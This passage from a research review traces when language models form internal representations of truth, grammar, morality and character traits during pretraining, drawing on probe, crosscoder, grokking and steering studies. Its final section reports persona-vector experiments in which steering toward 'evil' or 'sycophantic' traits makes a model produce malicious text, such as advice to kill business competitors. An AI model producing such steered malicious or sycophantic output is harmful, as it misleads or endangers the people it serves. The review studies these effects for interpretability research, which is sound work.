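| 100,000 | 83.5% | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| 143,000 | 87.5% | 0.83 | 0.52 |

Ravfogel and colleagues see a weak version of the two phases here. Correct completions reached half their final level by about step 5,000, and the probe was halfway from chance to its best score by about step 10,000. The probe took about twice as long, compared with more than seven times as long in the small network, and both changes were gradual. The researchers suggest that the phases blur because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. They also found no evidence that normalisation created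 the separation in Pythia, where the truth signal built up gradually across many layers. They present their mechanism as one possible route to a truth representation, and probably not the only one.

Real models may not have a single truth direction either. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that some truth directions work for many kinds of statement and others for only a few, and that training after pretraining rearranges them. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes on early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated. At one early layer, a direction that reverses under negation explained about 38% of the truth-related variance, and one that does not reverse explained about 10%. The four-token language has no negation, so it cannot reproduce this problem.

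### What a network treats as true

In the artificial language, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject, and falsehoods are random, so a misconception repeated in most texts would count as true. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) made truth and error equally frequent by training transformers on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with an error. The score was the probability a network gave the correct solution, divided by the total it gave that solution and all the errors the generator could have produced. A network that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%.

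When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution a probability of 59.0%. Smaller networks' scores showed no preference for it, but those scores are probably too low, because smaller networks assign some probability to strings that never occurred in training. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, the correct solution got between 43.5% and 48.8%, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. So the networks had no preference for truth over a consistent falsehood. However, they slightly preferred the correct answers to those produced by a different false rule, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

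Krestnikov measured outputs and did not probe for a truth representation. But the result suggests that a network trained on two internally consistent sets of claims, one true and one false, might learn to distinguish them without representing either as true.

### Progress beneath a flat curve

Between batch 1,000 and batch 7,500, Ravfogel and colleagues' network hardly changed in how well it completed true texts. Several older experiments looked at what happens inside a network during such a plateau. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) used a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n random values, each +1 or −1, and the label is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k values determine the label.

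Sparse parity is an extreme case of a composed concept, because both labels are still equally likely when all but one of the relevant values are known. Judging whether an action toward a prisoner is right is the case k = 2, where the relevant values are whether the prisoner is guilty and whether he is jailed or freed. With n = 50 input bits, of which k = 3 are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three bits, and a partly correct set predicts the label no better than a wrong one.

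Accuracy stayed near chance for a long time and then rose quickly. Barak and colleagues' analysis shows that gradient descent can change the weights for the relevant values slightly more than the others from the first step, and this difference accumulates. The progress was visible in the largest change in any weight since the start of training, even while accuracy stayed near chance. If the network had been guessing at random until it got lucky, it would sometimes have succeeded early, but they saw no early successes in a million trials. For one idealised network with k of at least 3, they proved that when the input is long, the error is at least 49% for nearly all of the training time.

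In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later begins to answer new ones correctly. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs.

They worked out the finished network's method by analysing its weights. For each of five values of k, the network represents each number a as an angle, 2πka/113, so that adding numbers becomes adding angles, as on a clock face. For each possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which is largest when c is correct. It then adds up the five cosines, which peak together only at the correct answer.

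Nanda and colleagues then went back through training and measured how well the network did with only these five frequencies, and how well it did on its training examples without them. They found three phases:

| Epochs | Visible performance | Internal change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | The network memorises the examples |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both losses stay flat | The network relies more and more on the five frequencies |
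| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | The memorised answers disappear |

Weight decay, a part of the training procedure that steadily shrinks the weights, removes the memorised answers. The general method was in place well before the network could answer new questions. But the measurements require the five frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues knew only from the finished network. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, such progress measures typically depend on knowledge of the finished network. This limits their use for forecasting, and Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not predict when the jump would come.

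Later experiments tested whether the internal change controls the length of the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a small transformer to add neighbouring numbers in a sequence. The model received new examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorising. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the attention gradually shifted towards the right inputs. Multiplying the attention to those inputs by ten shortened the plateau, and halving it lengthened the plateau. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation that the shift in attention affects how long the plateau lasts.

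Model size affects whether a network generalises only some time after fitting its training data, a delay called grokking. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers on modular division, the inverse of multiplication in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. They separately measured how fast each size of network could memorise random answers. The smaller networks generalised as soon as they fitted the training data, even when they had ample capacity to memorise it. A delay appeared consistently only from around the size at which memorising became as fast as generalising. Their fitted curves also implied that, for primes above about 168, no size of network would grok in every run, and none did at the primes 197 and 199. In this task, then, training performance is a worse guide to what a larger network has learned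 than to what a smaller one has.

Evidence from a real language model is weaker. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten checkpoints of OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters that sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. After the loss on a group of training texts had levelled off, the routes that different texts took through the sub-networks kept becoming more alike, and scores on related benchmarks rose later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because it happened at different times for different groups. However, a language model sees most of its text only once, so a low loss doesn't necessarily mean that it has memorised anything. Benchmarks also test much more than predicting similar text. The result supports the claim that the model keeps changing internally after the loss levels off, but not that it follows the sequence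 Nanda and colleagues found.

### Concepts that ordinary prompts fail to bring out

A network may also be able to use a concept before ordinary prompts can elicit that ability. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles. They then prompted the generators for small blue circles, which were not in the training data.

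They define a concept's signal as how much the image changes when the concept's value changes. Increasing the contrast between red and blue made the networks learn colour sooner, and increasing the difference between sizes made them learn size sooner. This agrees with the theories in which networks learn concepts with strong signals first. When colour had the stronger signal, a network asked for small blue circles at first drew something closer to large blue ones. This error was temporary, much like the one in the example of the salmon that flies.

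For one combination of signals, Park and colleagues compared ordinary prompts with two interventions in five runs. With ordinary prompts, some runs produced small blue circles almost perfectly after about 8,000 steps, and others never did. One intervention steered the network by strengthening the component for "blue" in its internal activity, and the other used a prompt that asked for a stronger blue than usual. Both worked in every run from about step 6,000. Giving an earlier checkpoint the finished network's prompt-reading module also worked from about that point. This suggests that the network could already combine "small" with "blue" by step 6,000, and spent the remaining steps learning to connect prompts to that ability.

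The same interventions failed at earlier checkpoints, which suggests that they can't force the right picture out of just any network. Park and colleagues conclude that the ability appears suddenly, unlike the gradual change beneath grokking. This conclusion is less certain, because they judged the ability by the accuracy of the pictures, and accuracy can jump while the network changes gradually inside, as in modular addition.

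The gap can be much longer than 2,000 steps. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the network had to combine "female" with "wearing a hat". Ordinary prompts still failed after two million steps, but steering worked from about step 500,000. A gap also appeared when Park and colleagues hid the colour word in half of the prompts for red triangles. Exaggerated prompts for blue triangles worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary ones still failed in three of five runs after 2,000. Researchers who test only with ordinary prompts could therefore date a concept much too late, or miss it.

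These comparisons are possible because the researchers designed the data. Park and colleagues knew that no small blue circle had appeared in training, so a correct picture of one had to combine concepts in a new way. Ravfogel and colleagues knew which texts were false, controlled how many there were, and could rule out style as a clue. With web text, nobody can check every combination of concepts, and a statement may be false because its writer was mistaken, lying, joking or telling a story. These kinds of falsehood could each leave a different statistical trace, and a network might learn them at different times.

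## Concepts in general across the checkpoints of language models

Researchers know which concepts to look for when they have designed the training data. For a model trained on web text, they can instead search its activity for features and work out when each one formed. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) did this by training crosscoders on activity from a middle layer of each of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000.

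A crosscoder gives each feature a strength f, which all checkpoints share, and a separate direction at each checkpoint. Training includes a penalty that grows with f times the length of each direction. At checkpoints where the feature doesn't help reconstruct the model's activity, the penalty shrinks this length almost to zero. Ge and colleagues therefore use the length, called the decoder norm, to measure how strongly a feature is present at a checkpoint.

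To check the measure, they trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict whether a feature was active. The probes' errors fell as the decoder norm rose, with an average correlation of −0.87. But the labels came from the crosscoder itself, so the check shows that the norm tracks how readable a feature is, not that the feature stands for a concept.

### Most features begin near step 1,000

Most features followed one of two patterns. Some existed in the random starting weights, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others, which Ge and colleagues call emergent features, began to form around step 1,000 and reached full strength at different times. Some of these grew abruptly and others gradually.

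Emergent features usually persisted once they had formed. Most were present at more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints, close to the maximum of 21 checkpoints (66%) for a feature that starts at step 1,000.

Around step 1,000, the directions of most features also turned by almost 90 degrees. They rotated more slowly afterwards, and the final directions still resembled those from just after the turn. The turn may be less dramatic than it sounds, because Ge and colleagues' crosscoder leaves even an absent feature with a short direction, so the "earlier direction" of an emergent feature may be little more than a remnant. Either way, a probe fitted before step 1,000 would probably be useless later.

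The date is approximate because Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000. Ge and colleagues found the same date in two other runs of Pythia-160M from different random starts, and when they trained the crosscoder on different text. They also found it in a replication of GPT-2, where each step covers about a quarter as much text. If the amount of text determined when features form, we would expect GPT-2 to need about four times as many steps.

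The training schedule might matter more. *Learning to Read Out* reports that the output layers of three Pythia models reorganised most between steps 512 and 1,600. Warm-up, the opening stretch of training in which the size of the updates rises to its maximum, ends during this period. In OLMo-2-7B, the reorganisation peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, so it does not always happen around step 1,000. As a share of training, the timing was similar, at 1–3% of the way through OLMo's main pretraining stage and 0.4–1.1% of the way through Pythia's.

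### What the model learns before then

The loss falls fastest before most of these features exist. Ge and colleagues found that during this early period, Pythia's predictions closely matched the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs in text, and its loss approached the lowest value possible for a model that predicts from these frequencies alone. They divide training into a statistical learning phase followed by a feature learning phase.

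They also measured how much room the features take up. If dᵢ is a feature's direction and d̂ᵢ is the same direction scaled to length one, the feature's dimensionality is

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ · dⱼ)²

A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1, and two equally strong features that share a direction have ½ each. The total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose around the turning point, ending at about 70% of the available dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model first compresses the features present at its random initialization and then uses the freed space for emergent ones.

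Some concepts may still form in the first phase. *Learning to Read Out* tested whether the vectors in Pythia-160M's output layer, one for each token, separate categories from WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning. The separation improved most between steps 128 and 1,000. This may be because, according to the theory of word embeddings, how often words occur together carries a good deal of information about broad categories. A model could therefore learn such categories while it is still learning simple statistics, and a crosscoder on a middle layer might not show them.

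### Simple features before complex ones

Ge and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, to rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 to 5, based on the texts that activated each feature most strongly. More complex features tended to reach full strength later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about 10% of the variation in timing.

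The rating scale may be part of the reason. It gives a 1 to a feature that responds to a single word, a 2 to one that responds to synonyms or words of the same class, and a 5 to one that unites diverse contexts under a theme. Broad concepts and composed concepts can both score highly, although theory gives reasons to expect some broad concepts to form early and many composed ones to form late. Ge and colleagues also correlated complexity with the time when a feature peaks, which can be long after it begins to form.

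Using rules to pick out specific kinds of feature showed a clearer order of formation in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, arose between about step 1,000 and step 5,000. Induction features respond when a sequence repeats. If "Mr Dursley" has already appeared, such a feature becomes active at the next "Mr" and helps the model predict "Dursley". Induction features arose mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did features that are active throughout a particular kind of context. Induction relies on information about previous tokens, so this order fits the theory that networks learn parts before the things built from them.

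### When a feature starts to affect a task

Ge and colleagues also estimated how much each feature in Pythia-160M contributed to choosing the right verb in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came earlier in training than features that mark phrases such as "near the desk", which separate the noun from its verb. Three features were each the largest contributor at different points in training, so the model kept changing how it did the task.

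Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted performance, while removing random ones had far less effect. Keeping only the most important features usually preserved performance. The exception was a task in which the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", perhaps because this task depends on many features working together.

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) dated features mainly by this kind of measurement. They studied one-billion-parameter Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models, using crosscoders on two or three checkpoints at a time. They chose checkpoints around jumps in accuracy or in the model's internal activity. The Pythia checkpoints came after about 128 million, 1 billion and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64, 512 and 2,000) and at the end of training.

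Their score for one sentence is

m = log p(wrong verb) − log p(correct verb)

A feature's indirect effect, IE, is the change in m when its strength is set to zero. It is positive if the feature helps the model choose the correct verb. With three checkpoints, the relative indirect effect at checkpoint c is

RelIE_c = |IE_c| / (|IE₁| + |IE₂| + |IE₃|)

The three values add up to 1 and show how a feature's influence is spread over training, but not how large that influence is. The table gives examples from Pythia-1B.

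| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion tokens | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Man", alone or within a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

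Accuracy on verb agreement rose from near chance to over 90% by 4 billion tokens of training and then levelled off. Features for particular words or word pieces mattered most at first, and features for whole grammatical groups became more important later, even after accuracy had stopped improving. OLMo showed a similar trend over a longer period. A flat test score is therefore poor evidence that a model has stopped forming concepts.

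The dates are very coarse. A feature that matters only at the end of training could have formed at any time after step 2,000, a span that covers nearly 99% of the run. The trend also depends on labels that Bayazit and colleagues wrote by hand for the ten most important features at each checkpoint. The labellers did not see the RelIE values, which reduces the risk of bias, but they found no clear interpretation for many early features. The crosscoder is least accurate at the end of training. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens and by 0.54 at the final checkpoint.

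Bayazit and colleagues tested RelIE by removing features from Pythia one at a time. The relative damage at different checkpoints had an average rank correlation of 0.95 with RelIE and 0.79 with relative decoder norm. RelIE has an advantage here because it estimates almost the same thing the test measures. The lower correlation still suggests that decoder norm is only a fair guide to when a feature starts to matter.

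In the multilingual model BLOOM, the ten most important features for number agreement in each language overlapped moderately between languages after 6 billion tokens of training. The overlap dipped slightly for several languages at 55 billion tokens and was clearly higher at 341 billion, especially among languages written in the Latin script. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of those that Hindi shared with other languages detected punctuation or brackets. This broadly agrees with Doshi and colleagues' explanation that a network has to learn the rules of each language before it can learn what the languages share.

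The tasks in both studies concern grammar, copying and keeping track of names. Neither study followed a safety-relevant concept.

### Does this contradict the evidence from verbs?

In Bayazit and colleagues' models, general features became important after specific ones. Jian and Manning found that GPT-2 learned to distinguish classes of verbs no later than individual verbs within a class, which looks like the opposite order.

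*Exemplars in Disguise* (Houghton and Kapatsinski, 2026) weakens the evidence from verbs by showing that the order can result from how Jian and Manning's two tests work. The class test can succeed however small the distances between verbs are, but the test for individual verbs requires the average distance within a class to exceed a threshold (0.01 in Houghton and Kapatsinski's version).

They simulated a learner that memorises each verb separately and has no classes at all. Its predictions start out the same for every verb and move smoothly towards that verb's true distribution:

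prediction = (1 − α) × uniform + α × true distribution

As α grows from 0 to 1, all the distances between verbs grow. From the beginning, verbs from different classes are usually further apart than verbs from the same class, so the class test tends to succeed first. In 85% of 5,400 simulations, this learner appeared to learn classes before individual verbs.

A second learner counted the words that occurred with each verb, starting from an assumption, of adjustable strength, that all words were equally likely. It appeared to learn individual verbs first when this assumption was weak and classes first when it was strong. Jian and Manning's counting baseline used only one setting, so it does not rule out memorisation.

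Even if GPT-2 learns verb classes first, the two findings are compatible, because one concerns the model's predictions and the other its internal features. Suppose a model has one feature for "vans" and another for "elitists", and each makes a plural verb more likely. The model then treats both nouns as members of the same class, although no single feature represents plural nouns. A general feature could later replace both features with little change in accuracy, which is roughly what Bayazit and colleagues observed.

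The verb classes also appeared earlier than most emergent features. Jian and Manning could already see the classes in GPT-2's predictions at step 300, while Ge and colleagues, who studied a GPT-2 run from the same set of replications, found that most emergent features appeared only around step 1,000. The class behaviour therefore began during the phase of simple statistics, when the model may not have needed a separate feature for each class. Researchers could test this explanation by applying both methods to the same checkpoints.

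### How a crosscoder can give the wrong date

According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, gradual drift can make an old feature look new when researchers compare checkpoints. Crosscoders are meant to prevent this, but they can introduce errors of their own.

A crosscoder could mistakenly combine two unrelated features from different checkpoints. Ge and colleagues argue that training discourages this, because unrelated features are active on different texts and combining them would make the rebuilt activity less accurate. They also report that their features had consistent interpretations, which would be unlikely if such mixtures were common. They also trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint. The crosscoder rebuilt the activity about as well as these autoencoders did, with a similar number of active features, so sharing features across checkpoints did not seem to reduce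 accuracy much.

The opposite mistake, splitting one feature into several, does happen. In Pythia-160M, Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each appeared and disappeared abruptly, during a different period of training. They found similar features in crosscoders of different sizes. Almost every checkpoint after step 2,000 had exactly one such feature, but larger crosscoders used more of them to cover training. They say that splitting is rare and mainly affects features that are active very often. They suggest that the crosscoder uses a new feature because the concept's pattern of activity changes slightly during training.

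Splitting can make a concept seem to form much later than it did. The model represented repeated text from about step 2,000, but dating only the last of the three features would put the onset far later. The same problem could partly explain the late dates for induction and context features in the larger model, although Ge and colleagues did not report splitting there.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two errors in crosscoders that compare a model before and after chat training. In complete shrinkage, the sparsity penalty makes a feature look absent from one model even though it is present there. In latent decoupling, both models represent the same concept, but the crosscoder uses different features for it. Many features that seemed to exist only in the chat model showed one of these errors, though some were new.

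Either error could make a feature seem to form at a later checkpoint than it did. Both are associated with the standard L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to a feature's strength. Bayazit and colleagues use this penalty. RelIE does not avoid the problem, because a feature with no direction at a checkpoint has no measured effect there. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that levels off for strong features, which may make shrinkage less common.

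### Following features by when they are active

Researchers can also train a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint and match the features afterwards, instead of using a crosscoder. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They treated two features as the same if their activity on 20,000 tokens had a correlation of at least 0.5.

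Stecher and colleagues found 51 lasting features in the smaller model, 73% of them already present at step 1,000, and 49 in the larger one, 59% of them already present at that step. This result follows partly from the definition. A lasting feature had to be present at four of the six checkpoints after the start, so one that first appeared after step 40,000 could not qualify. They note that under the strictest definition, presence at all six, every lasting feature was there by step 1,000, but this has to be true because step 1,000 is the first of the six.

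Features that were active on many tokens were far more likely to last until the end of training. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter of features at step 1,000 did so, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter. This fits the idea that networks keep features that many examples support, but "broad" here only means active on many tokens, so a feature for line breaks could count as broad. The method may also exaggerate the difference. Some narrow features were active on only about 100 of the 20,000 tokens, which makes their correlations noisier and a true match easier to miss.

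By step 1,000, the lasting features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still almost unrelated to the final ones. A feature can respond to the same thing throughout training while its direction changes. Someone monitoring a concept with a probe or steering vector would have to refit the probe or vector as training went on.

When Stecher and colleagues removed all 51 lasting features from the smaller model, its loss rose by 0.90. Removing 52 comparison features that were active about as often, but whose activity did not include that of any narrower feature, made no measurable difference. Almost all of the increase came from 19 lasting features with no clear meaning, many of which responded to broken characters or fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text. Removing only these raised the loss by 0.91, though with a very wide margin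 of error. Removing the 32 lasting features with clearer meanings had no detectable effect. The result therefore does not show that the model is built around a core of early abstract concepts.

### Keeping only what the predictions need

Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, asked how much of a layer's activity a model needs in order to make the same predictions. They split the activity into components and gave each one a weight z between 0 and 1. They then chose the weights that minimised

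change in predictions + λ Σz

where λ sets the cost of keeping a component. Finally, they ran the model on new text with the reduced activity in place of the original. For comparison, they also chose weights that preserved the activity itself. They repeated this at eight checkpoints and six layers of seven small language models.

Preserving the predictions took a median of 6.6% of the total possible weight and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, while preserving the activity took a median of 73.0%. The reduced activity that preserved the predictions missed about 96% of the original variation, so much of what a probe could read from these layers may have little effect on what the model predicts next.

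The 6.6% probably doesn't measure how many concepts a model needs, because Bernas and colleagues altered the output of only one sub-layer at a time. In a transformer, each sub-layer adds its output to a running total, so later layers still receive what the others contributed. In one French model, nearly a third of the selections kept no component at more than half weight, yet the predictions hardly changed. The altered sub-layer may have mattered little for the word being predicted in those cases.

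The share needed to preserve predictions rose by 25 to 32 percentage points between the first and last checkpoints of the three Pythia models, but by only one point in OLMo-1B. Despite the title of their paper, Bernas and colleagues do not identify when any concept becomes sufficient. They split the activity into components separately at each checkpoint and did not track individual components between checkpoints. Many of these components may not match any concept a person would recognise.

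## Truth, harm, morality and character traits across checkpoints

Crosscoders and sparse autoencoders find whatever features a model has, and the features whose formation researchers have timed with them mostly concern grammar, copying and names. To find when concepts such as truth, harm or morality form, researchers have usually chosen the concept first, collected labelled sentences for it, and trained probes at successive checkpoints.

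### Five distinctions in one model

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, made the first broad attempt. They used all 360 checkpoints of LLM360 Amber, which has about seven billion parameters, and tested five distinctions:

| Dimension | Source of the sentences | What the probe has to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA, questions that invite common misconceptions | Correct and incorrect answers |
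| Toxicity | ToxiGen, statements about 13 minority groups | Toxic and benign statements |
| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus examples written by GPT-4 | Statements that do and do not violate someone's privacy |
| Fairness | StereoSet | Stereotyped and other statements |
| Robustness | SST-2, sentences from film reviews | Original sentences and copies with some letters changed between upper and lower case |

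One probe for each of the 32 layers at each checkpoint makes 11,520 probes per dimension. Probe accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated, and was highest in the middle layers. Qian and colleagues conclude that models can distinguish all five kinds of concept early in pretraining.

"Early" is imprecise here because Amber's checkpoints are about 3.5 billion tokens apart and the main results show a rise without identifying when it began. There is also no word-only baseline for probe accuracy, so some probes may have relied on words that give away the label, and the robustness probe can succeed just by detecting odd capital letters.

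Qian and colleagues also tested whether a direction from an unfinished model would affect the finished one. They made a steering vector for truth from the checkpoint halfway through training and added it to AmberChat, a version of the finished model trained for conversation. For comparison, they made another vector from AmberChat's own activity.

| Measure | AmberChat | With the halfway vector | With AmberChat's own vector |
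|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful answers | 39.3% | 73.2% | 69.8% |
| Toxic outputs | 9.2% | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| MMLU exam score | 36.6% | 33.6% | 33.9% |
| Privacy accuracy | 50.6% | 61.8% | 51.9% |
| Fairness accuracy | 53.8% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The halfway vector increased truthfulness slightly more than AmberChat's own vector did, and the answers remained almost as informative. So the finished model still responds to a truth-related direction from much earlier in its training. But the halfway point comes after about 630 billion tokens, so this result is weak evidence of when the direction formed.

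The vectors also had side effects. A vector meant to improve fairness raised accuracy on StereoSet from 53.8% to 58.0%, but lowered the combined score for truthful and informative answers from 37.3% to 28.5%. The privacy and fairness tests are two-way choices, and AmberChat starts close to 50% on both, so small changes are hard to interpret.

Qian and colleagues used a statistical measure to estimate how strongly a layer's activity in the same training run depended on the labels and on the activity of the first layer, which stood in for the input. Dependence on the labels kept rising, while dependence on the first layer rose briefly and then fell for most of training. They interpret this rise and fall as the model first fitting the data and then discarding irrelevant detail. But the first layer also changes during training, so the fall need not mean that later layers discard anything.

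### Moral words, then moral context

Reblitz-Richardson dated the onset of concepts much more precisely, using 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B taken every 1,000 steps from the random start to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. The study used sentence sets for sentiment and syntax as well as the two moral sets, one with loaded words and one in which the moral judgment depends on context. The onset is again the point where average accuracy over the layers reaches 70%.

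| What the pairs test | Example of the contrast | Word-only classifier | Onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | betrayed or greeted a woman | 86% | step 1,000 | 96% |
| Sentiment | excellent or terrible food | 80% | step 2,000 | 98% |
| Moral meaning from context | lied to protect or to humiliate a brother | 63% | step 5,000 | 77% |
| Syntax | "handed the finished report" or "handed finished the report" | 59% | step 6,000 | 77% |

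The better single words predict the label, the earlier the onset, and the order matches the word-only column exactly. The onsets therefore don't show that the model learned about morality before grammar. We should expect this pattern because the probe reads the average activity over all the tokens in a sentence. If one loaded word determines the label, the average shifts as soon as the model treats loaded and neutral words differently, which it can learn from word frequencies alone. If the label depends on a combination of words, some layer has to combine them first.

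The order of onsets therefore cannot separate moral complexity from differences in vocabulary, as Reblitz-Richardson accepts. Four sets would also fall into a given order by chance one time in 24. Some of the gaps between onsets are uncertain too. Step 1,000 is the first checkpoint after random initialization, so the onset for loaded words could be anywhere in the first 2.1 billion tokens. Different splits of the context-dependent pairs gave onsets from step 4,000 to step 7,000, a range that includes the onset for syntax.

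The test on an unseen kind of pair gives stronger evidence that the model represents moral context. The finished model's probe scored 84.8% on this test, and the word-only classifier scored 59.8%. The results are hardest to explain by words alone in the group of pairs that varies the roles, such as the pair about the judge and the prisoner. The word-only classifier reached 57% within this group, while the probe reached 81% without having seen any pairs of this kind.

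The word-only classifier treats all words as unrelated, so it cannot learn that "safe" resembles "protect". A language model can, so a probe might do well just by detecting pleasant words. In one of the four groups, however, giving bread to a hungry stranger is the moral choice and giving it to a wealthy one is not, although "wealthy" is the more pleasant word. The probe still scored at least 80% on every unseen group, which counts against this explanation. A baseline that averages ordinary word embeddings would test it more directly.

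On this transfer test, accuracy was 55% at the start, 67% at step 2,000, 78% at step 5,000 and about 82% from step 9,000 onwards. It passed 70% by step 3,000, earlier than the onset in the table, probably because the onset averages over all layers, but the model represents moral context best in layers 8 to 10. The two moral concepts still emerge in the same order, but 2,000 steps apart instead of 4,000.

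Accuracy for loaded words and sentiment jumped within about 1,000 steps, while accuracy for moral context and syntax climbed over several thousand. The last two both levelled off at about 77%, which may be due to the model's small size or to the probe, which averages over tokens and so loses their order. Running the same test on larger models could help decide between these explanations, but Reblitz-Richardson has not yet done so.

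### What changes after accuracy levels off

Accuracy for loaded words reached about 95% by step 4,000 and then barely changed. Critical noise, the amount of random noise that makes a probe fail, can keep changing after that. Reblitz-Richardson calls a representation fragile if its critical noise is low.

Most of the apparent differences in the measure disappeared after rescaling for the size of the activity. Late layers tolerated up to 15 times as much noise as early ones before rescaling, but only about twice as much afterwards. The rescaled average for loaded words was 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so little hidden change remained.

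A fine-tuning experiment gives further evidence that fragility captures differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson briefly trained the step-1,000 checkpoint separately on each of three kinds of text: fables and fairy tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and Darwin's writings. Probe accuracy for loaded words ended at 74% or 75% in all three cases, but critical noise was 7.38 after the stories, 6.94 after Darwin and 5.63 after the repeated statements.

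Activity was also about 10% smaller in the model trained on repeated statements, so the size problem affected this comparison too. A corrected analysis, which used a different scale, gave 1.37 for that model and 1.75 and 1.87 for the other two. The difference between stories and repeated statements was 0.44, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.91. This is weak evidence that training on repeated moral statements leaves a more fragile representation than training on stories. Training on Darwin's writings produced a representation about as robust as training on the fables, so the variety of the text may matter more than its moral content.

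### Character traits

Character traits are harder to test with pairs of sentences, because they show in how a model continues a text. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) across 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens. It repeated the work on Apertus-8B, whose first available checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens.

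Models that have only been pretrained do not reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had the model continue a sentence about what a character called Alex would do. The prompt described Alex as, for example, cruel or kind, and gave a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet. Another language model scored each continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researchers kept only those that passed a threshold on both. The persona vector v is the average activity on continuations that show the trait minus the average on continuations that show its opposite.

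They then added the vector while the model continued new, neutral prompts:

h′ = h + cμ v/‖v‖

Here μ is the typical length of the model's activity at that layer, and c sets the strength. For evil, c was 0.5, so the added vector was half the typical length. Scaling by μ matters because that length changes a great deal during training.

The first checkpoint that gave working vectors was at 13 billion tokens, or 0.22% of pretraining. At 4.2 and 8.4 billion tokens, the model's continuations were incoherent or did not show the trait. The vectors may have formed earlier, since the method requires a model that can already write. The timing also varied by trait, so the 0.22% figure does not apply to character traits in general. The evil vector had almost its full effect by about 13 billion tokens, while the humour vector was still weak at the end of pretraining.

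Random vectors of the same length and vectors made after shuffling the labels had almost no effect on the scores. The real vectors had three to ten times as much effect, so the result does not come from disturbing the model arbitrarily. These controls do not show what the early direction represents. At 21 billion tokens, steering the model towards evil made it write that the only way to deal with business competitors was to kill them, but a direction for violent vocabulary could produce much the same text as a direction for a malicious character.

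The effect is modest in some settings. In the final pretraining checkpoint, the evil vector raised the average evil score by 11.2 points from a baseline of 1.5. Vectors made from descriptions, dialogues and stories about evil characters all worked, but the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, so the methods apparently don't all find the same direction for evil.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also tested the early vectors on the finished chat model, after choosing a new steering strength for it. Vectors from early checkpoints had an effect, and later vectors had a larger one. The effect of the earliest vectors is surprising because their cosine similarity with vectors from the end of pretraining was only about 0.3. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so 0.3 is a meaningful similarity, but the vectors still changed a great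 deal during pretraining.

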